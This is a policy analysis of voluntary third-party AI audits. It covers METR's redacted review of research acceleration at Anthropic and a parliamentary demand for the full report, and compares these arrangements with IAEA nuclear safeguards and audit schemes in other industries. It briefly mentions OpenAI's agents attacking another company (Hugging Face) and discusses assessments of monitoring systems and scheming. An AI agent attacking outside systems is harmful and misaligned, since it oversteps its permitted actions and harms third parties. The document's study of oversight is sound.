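Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on such material, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of key evidence that lists what it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

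METR concedes that its report doesn't achieve the transparency about evidence that Cotra had argued evaluators should aim for. The public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks is ideal. This is more of a problem because much of what Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts could help with such ambiguous evidence, but they can't see it.

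METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the following 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who left after three weeks might have published a different conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers can't judge how firm the final conclusion is.

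McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He argued that the details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

This second reason is a serious one, because publication could contribute to the danger that METR was investigating. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, since the information that would speed up a rival also gives Anthropic its lead. The argument is strongest for evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research, such as a new training technique, and weaker for evidence about how much faster the research has become. Without knowing which kind Anthropic removed, outsiders can't judge whether it redacted more than it needed to.

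Anthropic was also preparing to go public when the report came out, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It isn't obvious which result would have served the company's interests, since rapid progress might appeal to investors but might also alarm regulators, and it looks awkward for a company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown in September. McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and METR agrees that it could publish them freely.

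The redactions also make it harder to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. Cotra, who described the project as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. An audit should be able to settle this kind of question. But if Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, most people will be unable to judge who is right, because the best evidence is missing from the public report.

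### A public report and its private version

METR published a second document on 5 November, a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic released the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR read both the public and private versions, along with other non-public data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

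This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of what the public loses when a developer chooses what to show, because METR could compare two versions that the same company produced on the same subject. But METR also used data from outside the private version, so some of the understatement could be in both versions.

Anthropic's public statements on the subject may all have been true. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's November figures don't flatly contradict this, because they compare Anthropic's progress with its own past, and AI caused only part of the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a rough calculation gives:

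Increase due to AI = 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72

Pace without that increase = 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18

Speed-up from AI = 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6

So AI would be progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is still less than twice as fast. The true figure could be higher, since AI was already giving some help before October 2025. A company's statement about one measure can thus be defensible and still lead readers to underestimate another.

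Anthropic did disclose some bad news in its public report. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and revealed that it had an unreleased internal model. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the 186-page document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, as long as Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. He was right to attach that condition, but he and other outside readers had no way to check it. METR could check, and it found that the report left out something important about acceleration.

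The understatement may be unintentional. The figures that show acceleration most clearly are probably also the ones that competitors would most like to see, so a company that removes confidential figures will tend to understate the acceleration. Readers see the same understated acceleration whatever the company's intent. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing more detailed estimates, so the public knows that the August report understated the acceleration, but not by how much.

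METR's review of the previous risk report, from February, shows why access to both versions matters. METR (2026) notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which the evaluators had seen through other projects. They didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. They could still criticise the argument, and METR judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, a survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

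An outsider can often spot a weak argument in a public document, but must see what the company left out to spot a misleading omission. If other developers publish risk reports that rely on private versions, a reviewer who compares the two and reports the direction of any difference would give the public useful information while revealing few trade secrets.

### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

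On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted acceleration report. According to Faisal, Byrne wanted the report by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to share the full report or the omitted parts. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter gives general reasons for the redactions but doesn't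 explain each one.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity doesn't prevent confidential disclosure to a committee whose job is to scrutinise the risks. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

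Byrne has the stronger argument. White objects that rivals could use the information, but rivals wouldn't see a confidential copy. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since members of parliament don't usually work under the security rules that bind METR's staff. A committee would also need technical help to interpret ambiguous data. To address these concerns, Anthropic could, for example, let a few people read the report in a secure room, or let AISI, which already handles sensitive information from developers, check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. A second opinion from someone who had seen everything would reassure the public more than another statement that the redactions were necessary.

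The committee had already recorded evidence, in its AI safety report *Guardrails for Growth*, that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access and that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It recommended a regulator with legal powers to require independent verification of safety claims. Anthropic's refusal illustrates the committee's point fairly well, because the company gave METR access voluntarily and can decline to go further.

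### Why these cases can't stand for the industry

The table compares the terms of the four assessments. The last column lists the checks that someone can make without access to the developer's records.

| Assessment | Dates in 2026 | Outsiders | Disclosure of redactions | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents | 16 February to 16 March | METR | Allowed; METR noted only those it considered highly relevant | Tests of public models; system cards |
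| OpenAI's monitoring system | 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Not allowed independently | Almost nothing |
| Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site; report on 26 August | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood | Important ones noted in the report | Consistency with OpenAI's own account |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | METR | Allowed; METR reported that most of the key evidence was missing | Scores of released models |

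METR took part in all four assessments. It has more experience of deep access than any other private evaluator, but a blind spot in its methods could affect every report. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so if it lost a developer's goodwill, it would lose access rather than funding.

One reason to trust METR's statements about redactions is that they vary between assessments. In the *Frontier Risk Report* and the Hugging Face report, METR stated that no important redactions had gone unmentioned. In its Anthropic assessment, it said prominently that much of the best evidence was missing. If METR routinely hid problems to protect developers, it probably wouldn't have said this about a company that had recently given six METR staff desks and laptops. This reasoning doesn't apply to the OpenAI pilot, where METR had no right to make such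 a statement on its own.

All four assessments also found something uncomfortable for the developer, which reflects well on both the assessors and the developers. But four cases can't show how often two skilled researchers with three weeks would miss a flaw, so it is still unclear how much assurance a clean result would give.

The sample of companies is even smaller than the sample of cases. Only Anthropic and OpenAI allowed an investigation on their premises or into their detailed research data, while Google and Meta appear only in the joint report. METR's February 2025 list of companies with published safety policies also includes Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI, but these assessments cover none of them, nor any Chinese developer.

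Companies that volunteer probably differ from those that don't. Anthropic proposed some of this work, which a company with chaotic records or careless monitoring would be less likely to do. OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation after its agents had attacked another company, when it badly needed a credible outside account. If a fifth company had left the *Frontier Risk Report* because it expected bad findings, this section would not mention it because of the silent exit clause.

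Problems found in these cases therefore generalise to other developers better than good results do. If outsiders found new flaws in the monitoring of both companies that let them look, it would be surprising if companies that have never let anyone look had none. But Anthropic's willingness to let METR contradict its public report is no evidence of whether Meta or xAI would allow the same. Even a developer's own past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will allow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR vouch for the redactions in one report but not in another.

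## Nuclear safeguards that states accept voluntarily

Since 1978, states with nuclear weapons have let the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA, or the Agency) inspect some of their civil facilities, although the main treaty on nuclear weapons doesn't require it. These states choose which facilities to offer and can withdraw them later. AI developers have only recently begun to let outsiders examine their internal records, so the Agency has had much longer to work out what it can conclude from voluntary access.

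### What safeguards check

Plutonium and enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Safeguards are the checks by which the Agency verifies that a state isn't diverting such material from civil use to weapons. They rest mainly on bookkeeping. A state divides its facilities into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and regularly measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. The basic calculation is:

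Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships out 40 kg and holds 519 kg at the end. It should hold 520 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate only to within 2 kg, the gap may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken a kilogram. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), which replaced Britain's earlier arrangement after Brexit, requires the Agency to state both the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

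The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, according to the US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021). They are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

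The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Safeguards check whether a state has kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons, and these five never made that promise, so it would not be a violation if an inspector found that the United States had turned plutonium into a warhead.

### Why the five states volunteered

During the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, because their power companies would have to host inspectors and keep extra records while American and Soviet companies would not. DTRA's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an overview by an American defence agency, traces the US offer to these negotiations. ONR's *IAEA safeguards*, by Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise explains voluntary offers as a way to ease concerns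 about commercial disadvantage.

Britain's voluntary offer agreement was the first to take effect, in August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a study of Britain's departure from the European nuclear community. The American one followed in 1980. The Soviet agreement of 1985 had a broader purpose. Its preamble, quoted in the IAEA Bulletin (1988), mentions wider membership of the treaty and further development of the Agency's safeguards. The second aim makes sense because inspectors could gain experience at types of plant that few other countries had.

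These agreements were meant to share a burden, set an example and help the Agency learn. They were not meant to show that the five had stopped making weapons, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not showing it. Some AI arrangements should also be judged by their purpose. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, for instance, is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. But a developer that cites such work as proof of its safety is using it for a purpose it was not designed to serve.

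### From the list to the inspection

A voluntary offer agreement starts with a list of facilities that the state draws up. The American agreement, INFCIRC/288, covers all facilities except those linked to activities of "direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities to exclude, and may add facilities to the list or remove them as it sees fit. Britain's agreement also allows exclusions only for national security reasons.

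China, by contrast, offered in 1985 to open "some of its civilian nuclear installations" without naming them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Its agreement, INFCIRC/369, took effect in 1989, according to the IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989). Outsiders can infer more from Britain's list, because the government must have had, or at least claimed, a security reason for leaving a civil facility off it. China's offer of "some" facilities gives them no information about the rest.

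The Agency then selects facilities from the list. It can mostly choose freely, although the American agreement requires a method that avoids discriminating between similar companies. In Britain, the government must report the nuclear material and provide design information for every listed facility, selected or not, and inspectors may visit to check the initial report. They carry out routine inspections only at the selected facilities.

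At a selected facility, inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, which Britain must keep for at least five years. They can measure the material independently, check that instruments work, and obtain duplicates of samples. They can carry out a special inspection if their information is inadequate. The American agreement requires the Agency to follow the same procedures as at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. An inspection of a selected American plant should therefore be as thorough as one in Japan, although inspectors may never visit plants that aren't selected.

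The state keeps some control over the inspectors. It can object to any individual the Agency proposes, much as OpenAI can reject members of Transluce's team. If repeated objections hinder inspections, the Agency's head can take the matter to its Board of Governors, which represents member states. The state can also insist that inspectors study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking copies away.

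Under both agreements, the Agency may publish only summaries of what it learns, and only if the Board decides to release them and the state consents. METR can publish far more about Anthropic than the Agency can about an American power station.

Finally, the state can withdraw what it has offered. To remove a selected facility, the United States must tell the Agency which facility, when, and how much nuclear material is inside. It normally does so in advance but doesn't have to in exceptional circumstances. Britain must always give advance notice. Both countries can also withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list.

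Inspectors record such a withdrawal as a removal, not a loss. If Britain gave notice and took 100 kg of plutonium out of the store in the example, the inspectors would expect to find 420 kg. If they measured 419 kg, the amount unaccounted for would still be 1 kg. The inspection would have the same result whether or not Britain had just moved 100 kg to its weapons programme, so it can reveal only a withdrawal that the state didn't declare.

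The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can call on a state to correct a breach and can report the breach to the United Nations Security Council. This is a weak threat against the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, because each can veto the Council's resolutions. They can also lawfully leave their safeguards agreements. Britain, for example, can end its agreement with six months' notice if it decides, after consultation, that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

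### How many facilities the Agency selects

International inspectors are unlikely to visit any given American nuclear plant. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, more than 265 of the facilities it licenses had gone on the eligible list between 1977 and about 2012, and the Agency had selected four of them. That is about 1.5%, although some of the 265 may have closed or left the list by then. The count is old and omits facilities that the NRC doesn't license, but it shows that the Agency may select only a small share of eligible facilities for inspection.

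All five states had agreements in force in 2006, but the Agency applied safeguards at selected facilities in only four of them, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006*. The fifth state's offer led to no such inspections that year. By 2024 the Agency was applying safeguards in all five.

Much of this is due to money, and the head of the Agency's safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, has described its resources as limited. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations across 190 states, an average of about two per location. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared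 responsibility* (2026).

The Agency has good reason to carry out most of its inspections in non-nuclear-weapon states. An inspector who finds plutonium missing there may have uncovered a secret weapons programme, whereas the United States already has nuclear weapons and can lawfully make more. The preamble to the American agreement discourages the Agency from spending more on inspections than the agreement's purpose requires.

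AI evaluators are also short of people, and they have less freedom to choose where to work. METR's team at Anthropic might learn more at a developer that has never let anyone in, but it can't go there without an invitation. The Agency faces this problem in the nuclear-weapon states, but it can concentrate on countries where inspection is compulsory.

The offers probably did not equalize the commercial burden. A power company in a non-nuclear-weapon state has to accept safeguards, while most American companies only have to accept the possibility of them. Some non-nuclear-weapon states remained dissatisfied. When the Agency's members negotiated stronger inspection rules in the 1990s, a major issue was how far the rules should apply to everyone else, according to ONR's *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations*. The offers worked better as an example to other nuclear-weapon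 states, since all five eventually made one. It is harder to tell how many other countries joined the treaty because of the offers.

### How the Agency words its conclusions

The Agency publishes conclusions each year about the states it inspects. The wording of these conclusions depends on what access it had. The AI Assurance Levels would work somewhat similarly for companies.

The most important difference is between declared and undeclared material. A comprehensive agreement lets inspectors check whether a state's declared material is where it should be, but gives them fewer means of finding a secret plant. In 1997 the IAEA Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires a state to provide more information and admit inspectors to more places. An IAEA brochure describes the aim as credible assurance both about what the state has declared and that there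 is no undeclared material or activity.

The table summarises the conclusions for 2025. It leaves out Iran, which the Agency dealt with separately.

| Arrangement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
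| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with the old version of an exemption for states with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Agreement on specific items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
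| No comprehensive agreement in force, although the treaty requires one | 3 | None |

The strongest conclusion covers "all nuclear material", and the next strongest covers only "declared nuclear material". For the five nuclear-weapon states, the Agency limits its conclusion to material "in selected facilities". Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the full wording, which also allows for lawful withdrawals. Without these limits, the Agency would be claiming that all nuclear material in the United States is in peaceful use, although the country has thousands of warheads.

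More access doesn't automatically lead to a stronger conclusion. Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which allows broader inspections, 63 (about 46%) still have the weaker conclusion rather than the broader one, because the Agency hasn't finished evaluating whether they have undeclared material or activities. *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms these numbers. An AI evaluator who has just received deep access may likewise need months of work before she can conclude anything more than she could have from outside.

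All five nuclear-weapon states also have Additional Protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards*. But an Additional Protocol can't support a conclusion about all of a state's nuclear material if the state is allowed to keep its weapons programme out of view. The American protocol, for instance, has a national security exclusion.

States have a reason to want the top conclusion. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running, and its regulator called it the highest level of assurance the Agency provides, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. The conclusion also allows the Agency to streamline its inspections there. A country that has been open for years therefore gets a better conclusion and perhaps less disruption. AI developers have no comparable incentive, because no recognised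 body awards grades that depend on access.

The Agency also says when it can't reach a conclusion. It reported no conclusion for the 11 states whose old exemptions restrict it too much, even though most of them probably have very little to inspect. Its statement for 2006 gave both the number of nuclear-weapon states with agreements and the number where it had applied safeguards, so readers could see that one state was missing from the second count. METR couldn't give a comparable count in its report on four AI companies because of the silent exit clause.

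AI auditors could easily adopt this style of wording. In the earlier example of the exempted training runs, the auditor might write: "We found no failures in 5 runs that we chose at random from the 16 the developer offered. The developer excluded 4 others." This is much more informative than "we found no failures in a random sample" because it lets readers do the sampling arithmetic themselves. But the auditor can write this only if she knows about the other 4 runs and the developer lets her mention them.

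### Iran: when a state stops volunteering

Iran isn't a nuclear-weapon state, so it must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It has never ratified an Additional Protocol, but it applied one voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. Iran stopped in 2006 after the Board decided to report it to the Security Council. It resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and stopped again after the United States left the deal.

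While the Additional Protocol applied, inspectors could visit places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, often at short notice. The 2015 deal also let them monitor the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When Iran ended this access in 2021, the Agency could still inspect declared material under the comprehensive agreement, but it later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and storing. Even if Iran had resumed full cooperation, inspectors could not have fully reconstructed what had happened while they lacked access.

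Iran also refused to provide early design information about new facilities and stopped accepting some of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. In a September 2025 statement to the Board (*U.S. Statement*, 2025), the United States cited the Agency's own report and complained that Iran wasn't allowing any verification under the 2015 deal. The United States was not a neutral critic, since it had left that deal and had bombed Iranian nuclear sites three months earlier, but the Agency had reported the same loss of access.

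By then Iran had also cut back compulsory inspections. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the Agency withdrew its inspectors for safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November, but not to the bombed ones. Iran then cancelled an agreement on how inspections should resume, and another war began in February 2026.

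In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran hadn't diverted declared material (IAEA, June 2026). Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran hasn't told the Agency how much survived or where it is (Kelly, 2026). The Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believed that an interim peace accord in June 2026 required Iran to admit inspectors, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to do so.

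The Agency still had no access to the bombed sites in November 2026. It didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. The Agency had received no information on the state of Iran's declared facilities and material, except for the Bushehr power station, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

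Iran argues that its comprehensive agreement has no provisions for wartime, and blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. Its full case appears in Tabnak's *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران* (2026). Grossi insists that a state cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. He may well be right about the law, but a state whose facilities have just been bombed has reasons to keep their condition secret even if it hasn't diverted anything. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would have been in peacetime, though the Agency still cannot rule one out.

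However, the Agency doesn't need Iran's permission to tell its Board publicly that it can no longer reach a conclusion, and it has done so repeatedly. An AI auditor couldn't do the same if its contract allowed access to end without public notice.

Grossi said that returning inspectors would first check whether their seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any was missing. An intact seal can provide assurance about months when no inspectors were there. AI auditors could use something similar, such as logs that reveal any later alteration, so that they don't have to start again after a gap between visits. Such logs would not show whether the developer had recorded everything.

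### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer that defines the scope of its own audit is in much the same position as a nuclear-weapon state that lists which of its facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may inspect. OpenAI, for example, limits what Apollo Research can examine, so Apollo's conclusions about OpenAI should be as narrow as the IAEA's conclusion about the facilities it selects from a state's list.

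The two also have similar rules about information. The American safeguards agreement limits the Agency to the "minimum amount of information and data" it needs, and the Frontier Model Forum uses almost the same phrase in its advice to AI developers. The rule works better for nuclear material than for open-ended AI investigations, because a state and the Agency know beforehand roughly what information an inspector needs, such as the material's quantity, location and composition.

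Another major difference is the material. Inspectors can measure plutonium, and a theft reduces the amount left. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Computing power is a closer equivalent because auditors can count chips, but the count would not show whether a model was safe.

The Agency also has a clear standard for what counts as diversion, even if it can't always detect it. Cotra points out that AI evaluators have no equivalent for the risk of losing control of AI.

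States may reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they can't replace the IAEA with a friendlier organisation, and its permanent staff will still have work if one country shuts them out. An AI developer that dislikes METR's findings, by contrast, could invite a different auditor the next year.

After Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, it still had a legal duty to accept inspections of its declared material, and inspectors could carry them out until June 2025. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would have to go back to testing public models. The European Commission could still use its legal powers, but nothing would oblige Anthropic to give another private evaluator access.

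The comparison is weakest on what the inspected party leaves out of inspection. Nuclear-weapon states are known to keep their weapons programmes off the list, as the treaty allows, and the public doesn't rely on voluntary safeguards for assurance about those programmes. With AI, an unreleased model or an excluded training run may be exactly what worries the public. An arrangement that works tolerably well for sharing a commercial burden could therefore be inadequate for AI, even if the auditors were as careful as the Agency.

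## Voluntary audits and certificates in other industries

Outside nuclear safeguards, factories, websites and manufacturers can often choose who audits them, or whether anyone does. Researchers and government investigators have tested several of these schemes by comparing auditors' reports with actual conditions. Nobody has yet done this on any scale for AI audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

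Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

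Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether better incentives would make auditors more honest.

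The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors in this group earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

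The colleges also checked a sample of these other plants to see how reliable ordinary audits were, and found that 29% of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because a very good result would have looked suspicious. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which brings the rate down to about 6%.

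If half of all readings should have been over the limit and auditors never failed a plant wrongly, 100 ordinary readings would include 50 true passes and 29 false ones, so 37% of the passes would be false. Under the new terms, 11% of the passes would be false.

Some firms worked in both groups, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two sets of terms, so it didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts, which fits the fact that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

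Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business despite the repeat checks. If auditors earned too little to cover the cost of the measurements, they wouldn't take them even if they were randomly assigned. And if auditors were paid more but not checked, they could still take bribes.

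The Gujarat audits were compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity, although around 30% of the plants in the study still didn't submit one in a given year. In a voluntary scheme, an AI developer can refuse its assigned auditor, so random assignment would work only if developers agreed in advance to accept any auditor assigned from a shared pool. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for auditors without significant commercial ties to the developer, but they would still let the developer choose among them.

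Central payment would be easier to arrange, but like METR's refusal of fees, it wouldn't remove the pressure to get invited back.

The repeat checks may be the most useful idea for AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, ideally without the developer knowing which ones. This would work for tests with a clear score, such as how many planted attacks a monitor catches, but less well for a judgement about whether a model is scheming, because a disagreement between two teams wouldn't show which was right. Duflo and colleagues had a physical quantity to measure against a legal limit, and they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

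Clothing brands and other buyers adopt codes of conduct for their suppliers and rely on private auditors to check compliance. According to the journal's summary, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

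This study was observational, so the differences could have other causes. For example, buyers might pay for audits mainly when they already suspect a supplier, and auditors would then find more violations regardless of who paid. But the result on payment is consistent with the one from Gujarat, and it comes from suppliers around the world.

The finding about repeat visits suggests a drawback to embedding evaluators. An auditor who returns to the same company learns where to look, as Charnock and colleagues expect of embedded teams, but may also grow friendly with the staff or stop noticing familiar problems. A developer could keep much of the experience by bringing in just one new person for each assessment, who would see the company afresh.

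But in another paper from the same year, Short and colleagues found that suppliers' working conditions improved more after audits when the monitoring was cooperative and when the auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. Conditions also improved more when suppliers faced a greater risk of exposure. A cooperative auditor may therefore be good for fixing problems, as METR and Redwood seem to have been at OpenAI, even if a more distant one would give the public more confidence.

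### Who volunteers

A voluntary certificate can mislead people even if the auditor is honest, because the companies that seek one may be less trustworthy than the rest. TRUSTe, a certification company, used to award privacy seals to websites that applied for them. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

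*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and gave each site a fresh email address to see whether spam arrived. By this measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, a higher share than among uncertified sites. The difference held among complex commercial sites alone, so it wasn't just because simple sites don't need a privacy seal.

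The likely explanation is adverse selection. A well-known site gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. If the certifier requires little, dubious sites will apply in disproportionate numbers and most will be certified. Edelman found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true without contradicting his conclusion. A certifier can turn away 12% of a bad group of applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average, and a site that improves its privacy policy may continue to send spam.

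This last possibility also weakens Edelman's case a little, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices, not the absence of spyware. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even by his measure, about 95% of the certified sites were fine, so the seal was a slight warning sign rather than proof of bad intent.

Adverse selection is probably weaker among leading AI developers. Few users knew anything about most of the hundreds of thousands of websites, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and journalists follow all of them closely. OpenAI's invitation to the Hugging Face investigators resembles a dubious site seeking a seal, but the reason for it was widely known. Adverse selection could become a bigger problem if dozens of smaller developers could buy a cheap certificate.

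In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole chemical industry worsened over the following years. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering over 100 management practices. All members had to adopt it. They assessed their own progress each year, and the programme did not require outside checks.

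King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They used data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

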